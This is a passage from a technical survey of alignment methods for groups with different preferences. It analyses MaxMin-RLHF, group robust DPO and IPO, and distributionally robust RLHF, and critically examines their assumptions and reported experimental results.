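Preference data rarely include group labels, so MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups by expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a mixture of models when nobody knows which data belong to which. It starts with one reward model per group and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
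2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from the annotators now in its group.

If annotator $h$ preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ in each of a set of comparisons, the first step selects

$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\ \text{from}\ h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose one group's model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another group's model gives each 0.5. After ten choices, the annotator is 29 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. After two choices, the first group is only about twice as likely, so there is still about a one-in-three chance that the annotator belongs to the second. EM often handles this uncertainty by splitting the annotator's data between the groups in proportion to their probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues use a hard version, which assigns all of the annotator's data to the more likely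 group.

The method needs no group labels, but it requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy case in which a model recovers two annotators' separate preferences without that information. This worked because the assumed model of the annotators' behaviour was correct. In general, binary comparisons may not contain enough information to separate unobserved groups, according to work by Chidambaram and colleagues discussed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). That survey mentions ternary feedback as one possible remedy.

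Some evidence supports fitting the groups and the reward models together. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares PREC, which does this, with methods that first model each user separately and then cluster the results. PREC recovered the groups more accurately, and the paper suggests this is because separate estimates are unreliable when each user supplies little data. The paper presents the joint approach as new, although MaxMin-RLHF already alternated between fitting the groups and fitting the reward models.

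The developer must also choose the number of groups in advance. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which clusters annotators by how often they give the same label, requires the same choice. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Teh and Perez-Cruz, 2014), avoided it by using a Chinese restaurant process, a probability model in which the number of groups can grow with the data.

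Chakraborty and colleagues tested their clustering on three datasets, each with 60 simulated training users split evenly between two opposed groups. After four rounds, EM had placed every user correctly. This was an easy case, because everyone in a group followed the same instruction and the number of groups was known. They don't describe a clustering test with unequal groups, where protecting a minority matters most. At a ratio of 10:1, only five or six of 60 users would belong to the minority. EM might then split the majority in two and leave the minority inside one half, in which case the max-min objective would protect the wrong groups.

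### The max-min loop

Once each group has a reward model, the policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[r_u(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

In each iteration, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

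At each step, MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy only on the group with the lowest estimated reward, whereas group DRO shifts weight between groups gradually. When two groups have nearly equal rewards, small estimation errors can determine which one the policy learns from.

Group size no longer matters in this loop, but it still affects the accuracy of each group's reward model. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is more likely to contain errors that the policy can exploit. Zhong and colleagues address this problem in theory for groups with known membership. They let all groups share a set of learned features, so each group's data helps estimate the others' rewards. They judge a policy by the least favourable rewards that are still plausible given the data. Their framework covers the max-min objective and other rules for combining preferences.

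### Comparing rewards between groups

Choosing the worst-off group requires comparing rewards from separately fitted reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant $C_u(x)$ to all of group $u$'s rewards for a prompt $x$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine these constants, even though they can change which group has the lowest reward.

For example, let group 1 give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and let group 2 give them $s$ and $1+s$. The comparisons are the same for every value of $s$. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, the expected rewards are $p$ for group 1 and $s + 1 - p$ for group 2. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy makes these equal by setting $p = (1+s)/2$ when $s$ is between 0 and 1. It picks A half the time if $s$ is 0, three quarters of the time if $s$ is 0.5, and always if $s$ is 1 or more. An arbitrary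 constant that the comparisons cannot determine can therefore decide whether the policy splits evenly between the groups' preferred responses or always picks group 1's.

MaxMin-RLHF averages over prompts before it takes the minimum, so only each group's average constant matters. Chakraborty and colleagues do not mention normalizing rewards across groups. Their reward models may have ended up with similar averages, perhaps because of how training started, but the loss does not ensure this. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that changing these constants does not affect the Bradley-Terry loss, pairwise accuracy or rankings within a prompt, so checking accuracy would not reveal a problem.

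Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already described the problem for ensembles of reward models that differ only in their random seeds. If the models choose different constants, they wrote, the minimum across models is "meaningless". They added a penalty to the reward model's loss,

$$\kappa\; \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2\big],$$

with a small positive $\kappa$, which pushes the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses a penalty to stop the members of an ensemble from drifting apart. In the example above, centring the rewards in this way gives both groups 0.5 for their preferred answer and −0.5 for the other, and the policy picks each answer half the time.

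For groups of people, this choice hides some real differences, because it sets every group's zero at the average answer in the training data, even if one group finds nearly all of those answers good and another finds nearly all of them bad. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum worked less well than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Their models' scores differed because of errors, though, whereas groups of people can disagree and all be right about what they prefer.

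Zhong and colleagues fix one constant, $C_0$, for all groups. They warn that a different value may change the best policy, but it does not under the max-min objective, because adding the same amount to every group's reward leaves the order of the groups unchanged. The result does depend on the assumption that all groups have the same constant, which comparisons cannot confirm.

*Two is better than one* (2026) uses another normalization, which is unsuitable for finding the worst-off group. The method combines two automatic reward signals. For each prompt, it subtracts each signal's mean over the policy's answers and divides by that signal's standard deviation. This keeps the signal with the larger scale from dominating, but if each signal were a group's reward, every group's average would be zero.

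Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward would work better, because it would measure how much each group gains from training, much as excess loss measures a model against a reference. The constants cancel, so if the reference policy gives A and B equal probability in the example, the max-min policy does too, whatever $s$ is. But this method treats the starting point as fair, so a group gets no priority for being badly served by the reference policy.

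Asking annotators to rate single answers would fix the zero point of the reward scale, because adding a constant to every reward would change how well the reward model fits the ratings. But the groups would then have to use the rating scale in the same way, or the group that grades most harshly would look worst off.

Reward differences learned from comparisons are larger when annotators choose the better answer more consistently. Careless annotators therefore get smaller reward differences than careful ones with the same preferences, and the objective treats them as if they had less to gain or lose.

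### Positive and concise film reviews

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. The majority group, which accounted for 80% of the preference data, preferred whichever of two reviews a sentiment classifier rated more positive. The minority group, which accounted for the rest, preferred the shorter review. With a single reward model, the policy wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were positive and short.

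The two groups' preferences were compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. A simple grid-world test, in which a vehicle delivers goods to two groups, also had a solution that satisfied both. Pooling the review preferences should have kept some preference for brevity. If the majority was indifferent to length, the shorter of two equally positive reviews should have won about 60% of the pooled comparisons. The policy's failure to write short reviews may therefore have an additional cause, such as a link between length and sentiment in the data.

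### Opposed instructions for Tulu2-7B

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an openly available chat model from 2023, with GPT-4 as the annotators. GPT-4 followed one of six instructions, in three opposed pairs. The first pair asked for answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand (P1A) or that only a PhD student in the field could understand (P1B). The second asked for concise (P2A) or very informative (P2B) answers, and the third for friendly, funny (P3A) or unfriendly (P3B) answers.

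Chakraborty and colleagues first fitted a single reward model to different mixtures of P1A and P1B users, with P1B as the minority.

| Ratio of P1A to P1B | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

This agrees with the weighted average that the theory predicts. About three quarters of the drop in accuracy on the minority's pairs had already occurred at a ratio of 2:1. At that ratio and higher, the reward model misranked more than half of those pairs.

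The balanced result suggests that the groups' preferences were less opposed than their instructions. If the groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, their accuracies would add up to 1. They add up to 1.37, so on identical pairs the groups would have agreed at least 37% of the time, presumably because some answers were better by both groups' standards. One policy could therefore improve on the base model for both groups.

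In the final test, GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won. The ratios refer to standard RLHF with a single reward model. The B groups are the minorities.

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
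| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 policies by an average of 11.8 points for the three minorities, and by 14.9 points for P1B. But balancing the data alone, as in the 1:1 row, brought 7.5 of those 11.8 points. The 1:1 row is also the fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF probably had balanced data too, given that Chakraborty and colleagues describe their clustering only for evenly split users.

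MaxMin-RLHF scored 4.3 points higher than the 1:1 policies for the B groups and 1.4 points higher for the A groups. With 50 independent verdicts, the standard error is about 7 points for a win rate near 50% and about 10 points for the difference between two such rates. Even the 8-point advantage for P1B is smaller than one standard error. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher in all six columns, which is mild evidence of a real gain, but the columns are not independent because they share prompts and each pair shares a policy.

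Some of the win rates are also impossible with 50 yes/no verdicts, which can only produce even percentages. Counting ties as half a win would allow odd percentages but not 51.97%. Several other values, including 57.78% and 46.67%, would fit 45 verdicts, so the evaluation may have left out some answers. The paper does not explain how the win rates were calculated.

GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so a policy that matched its quirks in applying "unfriendly" or "informative" would benefit in both training and testing. Every simulated member of a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, whereas real people who share a country or an age group often disagree.

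## Group robust preference optimization: worst-group weighting without a reward model

Group robust preference optimization applies group DRO to the DPO loss, so it needs no reward model. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on survey answers from five countries and improved results for the worst-served country over ordinary training. Their prompts name the country, so the model can vary its answers by country. The method therefore evens out how well the model learns each group's preferences, but it does not address what to do when groups with opposite preferences must share one answer. It also compares groups by raw loss, which stays high for a group whose members disagree.

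### A worst-group loss with the group named in the prompt

Each comparison in the data carries a label for the annotator's group $g$. Ramesh and colleagues add this label to the prompt, as a number or as text, and call the result $x_g$. They then minimize the largest group loss,

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x_g, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}_g}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\pi(x_g, y_w, y_l)\big)\big],$$

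$$h_\pi(x_g, y_w, y_l) = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_g)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_g)}.$$

Here $h_\pi$ measures how far training has shifted the log odds towards the preferred answer. This version of the method, called GR-DPO, avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem of unknown zero points because its loss depends only on differences in reward.

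When two groups have opposite preferences, the worst-group loss stays at 0.69 or more unless the prompt includes a group label. The label lets the policy give each group its own answer, so both losses can fall towards zero.

A result in the paper makes this more precise. Ramesh and colleagues also tried moving the worst case to the second stage of RLHF, where the policy would maximize the lowest group value of the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty. For group $g$, that value equals

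$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log Z(x_g)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_g)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x_g)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the exact solution behind DPO. The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. One policy is therefore best for every group at once, and taking the minimum over groups changes nothing. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that robustness has to enter earlier, when the model learns the preferences.

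The proof requires each group to have its own prompt. Without a group label, the policy has a single distribution over answers and cannot match two different solutions. MaxMin-RLHF addresses this conflict, which group robust preference optimization rules out by assumption.

With unlimited data and capacity, a policy given the group label would reach the lowest possible loss for every group even if it were trained on the average loss. Worst-group weights can therefore help only because real models have limited data, capacity or training time.

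### The algorithm and its correction for group size

Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $N_g$ the number from group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ that group's weight. Each step of the algorithm has three parts:

1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$ and a comparison from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta N \ell / N_g)$ and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on this comparison, multiplied by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

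The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. In the five-country data, China supplies 309 of the 2,539 comparisons and Japan supplies 712, so the factor is 8.2 for a Chinese comparison and 3.6 for a Japanese one. The algorithm draws Chinese comparisons less than half as often as Japanese ones, which cancels the difference in the factor. On average, each group's weight therefore grows with its average loss.

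Drawing every group equally often would make the correction unnecessary. Ramesh and colleagues analysed both options and chose the first as the more numerically stable. Their bound on its expected error after $T$ steps with $K$ groups is

$$2\sqrt{10\,\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2 \ln K}{T}},$$

where the constants $B$ limit the size of the parameters, gradients and losses. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. If the algorithm draws groups equally often, $K$ replaces $N/\min_g N_g$, which is never smaller than $K$. For the five countries, the ratio is 8.2 instead of 5, so the bound is 28% larger. With a group that supplies only 1% of the data, the ratio is at least 100. The guarantee is therefore weakest for data with a very small minority.

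The theorem requires a convex loss. The DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model gives such a policy. However, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned all layers with small add-on matrices (LoRA) in their language model experiment, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, while the algorithm returns those from the last step.

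### A squared loss and a trade-off parameter

DPO can overfit when the data contain only one judgement per pair of answers. The preferred answer then appears to win every time, so the loss keeps falling as $h_\pi$ grows. The policy can drive the other answer's probability towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a finite target for $h_\pi$ instead. The group robust version, GR-IPO, is

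$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\left[\left(h_\pi - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over the comparisons from group $g$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the preferred answer by about 150.

For log-linear policies, each model update is a weighted regression with an exact solution. If the rows of a matrix $S$ hold the feature differences between preferred and rejected answers, and a diagonal matrix $W$ holds the weights $\alpha_g/N_g$, the best parameters are

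$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}.$$

Because minimax training often lowers average performance, Ramesh and colleagues also give an objective that mixes the average and the worst case:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

The developer chooses $\chi$ and the fixed weights $\mu_g$, and group $g$ has weight $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$. With five equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, each group's weight stays between 10% and 60%. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

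### Synthetic groups with different sizes and difficulty

The first experiments use a small artificial problem with two groups, eight actions and 300 comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with importance weighting, which divides each comparison's loss by the size of its group. Importance weighting gives every group the same total weight, as uniform sampling does in data mixing.

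The experiments covered three situations. In the first, the groups differed only in size, in a 20 to 80 ratio. In the second, the groups were the same size, but the annotators compared different kinds of action pairs. Pairs with similar rewards are harder to learn from, so one group was harder than the other. The third combined both differences.

Over 20 random seeds, GR-DPO and GR-IPO had the lowest worst-group loss in all three situations. They beat importance weighting by a small margin when the groups differed only in size, which importance weighting already corrects for, and by a larger margin when one group was also harder to learn.

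The two groups in these main tests have the same reward function. For each state and action, the paper defines a cosine feature and a sine feature for each of the state's two coordinates, written here as $c$ and $s$ for the first and $c'$ and $s'$ for the second. Group 0 orders the features as $(c, s, c', s')$ with reward weights $(1, 3, 1, 3)$, and Group 1 orders them as $(s, c, s', c')$ with weights $(3, 1, 3, 1)$. Both rewards equal $c + 3s + c' + 3s'$. The groups conflict only because one set of parameters has to serve both orderings, so this is a good test of limited capacity but doesn't test conflicting preferences.

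Two further versions in the appendix do have groups with different rewards:

| Version | Same rewards in both groups? | Features differ by group? | Results when one group is harder to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Yes | Yes | GR-DPO and GR-IPO have the lowest worst-group loss and reward error |
| "Same" | No | No | GR-DPO has the lowest worst-group reward error; GR-IPO does worse than plain IPO |
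| "Flipped" | No | Yes | GR-DPO has the lowest worst-group reward error |

Reward error is the true reward a group loses when the policy's top-ranked action replaces the group's best one. The "same" version is closest to a real conflict, because the policy cannot distinguish the groups and has to treat them alike. In this version, GR-IPO lowered the worst-group validation loss but had a higher worst-group reward error than plain IPO. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A lower worst-group loss therefore does not guarantee that the worst-off group gets better actions.

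### Five countries in GlobalOpinionQA

The main experiment uses Gemma-2B, a small open model, and GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions. For each question, it gives the share of people in a country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues used five countries and set aside 10% of the data for testing.

| Country | Comparisons | Share of the data (%) | Size correction $N/N_g$ | Test comparisons (approx.) |
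|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 22.5 | 4.4 | 57 |
| Egypt | 570 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 57 |
| India | 376 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 38 |
| China | 309 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 31 |
| Japan | 712 | 28.0 | 3.6 | 71 |

Each prompt asks what people in a named country think about a question, and the model answers with the letter of an option. The model was first fine-tuned on each country's most popular answer. IPO and GR-IPO then used that answer as the preferred one and a randomly chosen other option as the rejected one.

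Averaged over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. The paper shows these results only in plots. The axis marks run from 1,600 to 2,000 for worst-group loss and from 70% to 75% for worst-group accuracy, so the accuracy gain is probably no more than several points.

The losses are large because $\beta = 0.01$ sets the target for $h_\pi$ at 50, so every comparison starts with a loss of 2,500. A loss of 1,600 still corresponds to a typical distance of 40 from the target. The loss can therefore fall a long way just because the policy becomes more confident about pairs it already orders correctly, so accuracy is the better measure.

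The paper reports two kinds of accuracy. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if training shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. Log-probability accuracy requires the policy to give that answer the higher probability. If training raises the preferred answer's probability from 20% to 30% and lowers the rejected answer's from 60% to 50%, the pair is correct only under reward accuracy. Only log-probability accuracy reflects what a user would see, and GR-IPO also did better than IPO on it in the worst group.

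These comparisons are noisy. At 75% accuracy, the standard error for a single country's test set is between 5 and 8 percentage points. Averaging over seeds reduces this error only if the seeds also change the test questions, and the paper does not specify whether they do.

The training settings differed too. Ramesh and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and chose a rate for GR-IPO that was twice the rate for IPO. They lowered GR-IPO's rate when the worst-group validation loss stopped improving, and IPO's when the average validation loss did. Part of the gain may come from this schedule rather than the group weights.

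The survey experiments did not include importance weighting, but the group sizes suggest that it would not have produced the same result. The worst groups were numbers 2 and 5, which are Egypt and Japan if the plots follow the order in the text. Each has more than a fifth of the comparisons, so weighting all groups equally would have reduced their influence. GR-IPO increased their influence because the fine-tuned model was already less accurate on these two groups before preference training. If the numbering is right, this is good evidence that the adaptive weights had an effect that correcting for group size could not have had.

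In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to predict the most common answer in each country when the prompt names the country. The paper describes the goal as matching each country's distribution of answers, but the training data contain only the most popular answer from each country. If 55% of Indian respondents choose one option and 45% another, the data omit the second. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the conclusion in their conference slides, that carefully weighted versions of DPO and IPO are enough to align a model robustly with diverse groups.

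A deployed model would also need information about which group a user belongs to and whether that user wants an answer typical of the group. Every prompt in the experiment includes a country, so the results don't show how the trained model would answer a question about religion or politics from someone who had not said where they live.

The main limitation Ramesh and colleagues report is that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn. This follows from the objective, since average-loss training already treats such groups alike. The method also assumes the groups are known, and they suggest using clustering or expert advice when there are no labels.

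### Disagreement that no training can remove

Real annotators from one group often disagree about the same pair of answers. If a share $p$ of the group prefers the first answer, even a perfect model has an average DPO loss of

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The squared loss has the same problem. Its minimum is $p(1-p)/\beta^2$, at $h_\pi = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$.

| Share who prefer the more popular answer | Lowest DPO loss | Lowest IPO loss ($\beta = 0.01$) |
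|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 1,600 |
| 95% | 0.199 | 475 |
| Before training, any group | 0.693 | 2,500 |

Suppose one group agrees 60% of the time and another 95%. Training can lower the DPO loss by at most 0.020 nats on the first group and 0.495 on the second. Once the second group's loss has fallen below 0.673, the lowest loss the first group can reach, the first is always the worst group.

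The lowest possible worst-group loss is then 0.673. A policy can reach it by learning the first group perfectly while assigning only 51% probability to the second group's usual choice, whose true probability is 95%. Any further improvement for the second group leaves the objective unchanged.

The weights make this worse during training. If the policy has learned both groups perfectly and the step size is 0.01, the weight of the divided group relative to the other grows more than a hundredfold in 1,000 steps. The divided group's gradients mostly cancel on average, but individual comparisons still pull the policy in opposite directions, so the extra weight adds noise and slows learning for the other group.

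Neither experiment by Ramesh and colleagues could reveal this failure. In the artificial problem, the preferred action is always the one with the higher reward, and in the survey data, the preferred answer is always the most popular option. One country's questions may still be harder to predict because opinion there is closely divided, but no question has contradictory labels within a country.

Careless labelling raises the lowest possible loss, just as disagreement does. If annotators in the 95% group flip one label in ten by mistake, agreement drops to 86% and the lowest possible loss doubles to 0.405. *RE-PO* (2025) tries to separate error from preference by estimating how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that a noise-free preference lies behind every label. If it assumes the same preference for annotators from several groups, someone who consistently holds a minority view could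 look unreliable, and the method would then discount the people whom worst-group training is meant to protect.

### Measuring each group against its own best loss

As with text, the natural remedy is to use excess loss. In the example above, the excess losses before training are 0.020 and 0.495, so the group with clear preferences would gain weight at first and lose it once the policy had learned those preferences.

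Unlike ordinary text, preference data offer a way to estimate the irreducible loss, because several people from the same group can judge the same pair and their rate of agreement gives the estimate. With few judgements per pair, the estimate is too low on average. If the true split is 60 to 40 and three people judge each pair, all three agree 28% of the time, and the average estimate is 0.46 nats instead of 0.67. GlobalOpinionQA would make a good test because it contains the full distribution of answers for each country. Sampling preferred answers from these distributions would bring real disagreement into the data with a known irreducible loss.

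General statistical work supports the approach. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) also objects to comparing groups by absolute loss. It instead measures each group's excess loss over the best predictor for that group, and minimizes the largest excess. It shows that two groups from the same population can have different lowest achievable losses just because one has more test results on record. A high loss may therefore reflect missing information rather than how well the model treats the group.

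*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) gives guarantees for a similar objective, provided every group has enough data for differences in measured loss to be close to the true differences. Small groups are again the hardest to protect, because their lowest achievable loss is the hardest to estimate. Neither paper deals with preference data.

Weighting groups by a mix of reward and recent improvement, as *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues) does for reasoning tasks, would not solve the problem. The method scores task $k$ as $I_k + \lambda J_k$, where $J_k$ is the current reward and $I_k$ the latest improvement, and gives more weight to tasks with low scores. A large $\lambda$ brings it close to strict worst-task training. A smaller one gives more weight to tasks that have stopped improving, which makes sense for puzzles with correct answers that the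 model has yet to find. But in preference data, a group can stop improving because the policy has already learned everything its members agree on, and the rule would still give it more weight.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses a related imbalance in reinforcement learning. It identifies a weakness in normalizing rewards within a set of rollouts when users' rewards have different distributions, and modifies GRPO to treat diverse preferences more equitably.

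Some methods for data without group labels treat disagreement in the opposite way from GR-DPO. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tests a loss that discards data points on which annotators disagree. In an artificial problem where the best answers lay near both ends of a scale, ordinary DPO favoured the middle, while this loss largely recovered the best policy. However, discarding data points leaves less data to learn from, and a group with divided opinions would lose more of its comparisons than a group that mostly agrees.

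## Reward models and policies robust to shifts in preference data

Group robust preference optimization requires knowing which group each comparison came from. Other methods need no group labels and train for the worst case over all distributions close to the training data. These methods raised test scores in their developers' experiments, but mostly on new prompts, tasks or simulated rewards rather than on different people. Most also give extra weight to any comparison with a high loss, whether it reflects a rare preference or an annotator's mistake.

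### Reweighting each batch towards its worst comparisons

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, fit a reward model by solving

$$\min_r \; \max_{\mathcal{D}:\, d(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}) \le \rho} \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is the usual one for reward models. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}$ is the distribution of the training data, and the radius $\rho$ sets the size of the ambiguity set. The distance $d$ is mainly the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - p_i|$, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn $p$ into $q$.

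Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a minibatch of $n$ comparisons and compute the loss of each.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible while staying within distance $\rho$ of equal weights.
3. Multiply each comparison's gradient by its weight and update the reward model.

With total variation, the worst case moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In a batch of ten with $\rho = 0.2$, the weights of the two lowest-loss comparisons drop from 0.1 to zero, and the weight of the highest-loss one rises from 0.1 to 0.3. These weights are recalculated from scratch for every batch, whereas group DRO carries its weights over from one step to the next.

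This procedure can only shift weight among comparisons already in the data, so it cannot account for a view missing from them, however large the radius.

For reward models that are linear in known features, Mandal and colleagues show that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each using a minibatch of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case loss. Under this guarantee, halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many comparisons in total.

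The guarantee cannot hold for very rare preferences. Suppose one comparison in a million comes from someone whose preferences are the opposite of everyone else's. With a radius of 0.2, the worst-case distribution gives such comparisons about 20% of the weight. But the number of comparisons the theorem requires does not depend on how rare they are, and a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none.

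### Distributionally robust RLHF on new tasks

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. They tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows accuracy for models based on Gemma-2B, with standard errors over five runs. "Hard chat" consists mostly of pairs in which the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one.

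| Radius | Reasoning (%) | Hard chat (%) | Average of four categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The largest average gain, 0.6 points, is within the noise. At the radius that produced it, reasoning improved by 4.6 points (just under two standard errors), while hard chat fell by 2.5 points (more than three standard errors). Performance collapsed at larger radii, probably because a radius of 0.4 gives a single comparison in each batch at least 40% of the weight. With Mistral-7B, no radius improved the average.

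The paper also highlights a gain of 23.4 points on mathematical reasoning, but this comes from a single run at a radius of 0.4. Over five runs at that radius, overall reasoning accuracy was 14.7 points lower than with standard training.

In the second stage of RLHF, the policy maximizes its lowest value over nearby distributions of prompts. The convergence proof for this stage requires every prompt to keep a positive weight. With total variation, this condition fails for a batch of $n$ prompts whenever the radius is $1/n$ or more, because the prompts with the highest value then get no weight. The experiments also use PPO instead of the algorithm in the proof. With Gemma-2B and a radius of 0.1, robust PPO improved accuracy by 1.2 points on HHH Alignment, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and by 1.7 on MT-Bench, a set of judged chatbot answers. Larger radii made little consistent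 difference. The gains with Mistral-7B were much larger, but the standard PPO policy scored only 31% to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the baseline had evidently failed.

Robust DPO did better. With Mistral-7B and a radius of 0.4, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH Alignment and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT-Bench. It also rose by 2 points on test data from the training distribution, where ordinary DPO should have the advantage. So ordinary DPO was probably not well tuned, and part of the gain may not come from robustness to shift.

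### KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to DPO with two other distances. Their KLDPO limits the KL divergence between the worst-case and training distributions. The worst-case weights are then exponential in the loss $\ell_i$ of each comparison:

$$q_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}.$$

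The temperature $\tau$ depends on the radius and the losses. Xu and colleagues fix $\tau$ instead of the radius, so the size of the ambiguity set varies between batches. At $\tau = 0.05$, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. At $\tau = 0.005$, which they used for larger models, the factor is about 500 million, so the formula gives almost all the weight to the comparison with the highest loss in the batch.

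WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other when moving it further costs more. Unlike the other ambiguity sets, this one can contain comparisons that are not in the data but resemble some that are. The exact worst case is too hard to compute, so they add a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho_0 \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \|\nabla_z\, \ell(z_i)\|^2}.$$

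Here $z_i$ is a comparison, and the penalty grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in $z_i$. The mathematical justification covers only radii that shrink as the dataset grows. The practical method therefore protects against small variations in the data, which are much smaller than the shift to a population with different values.

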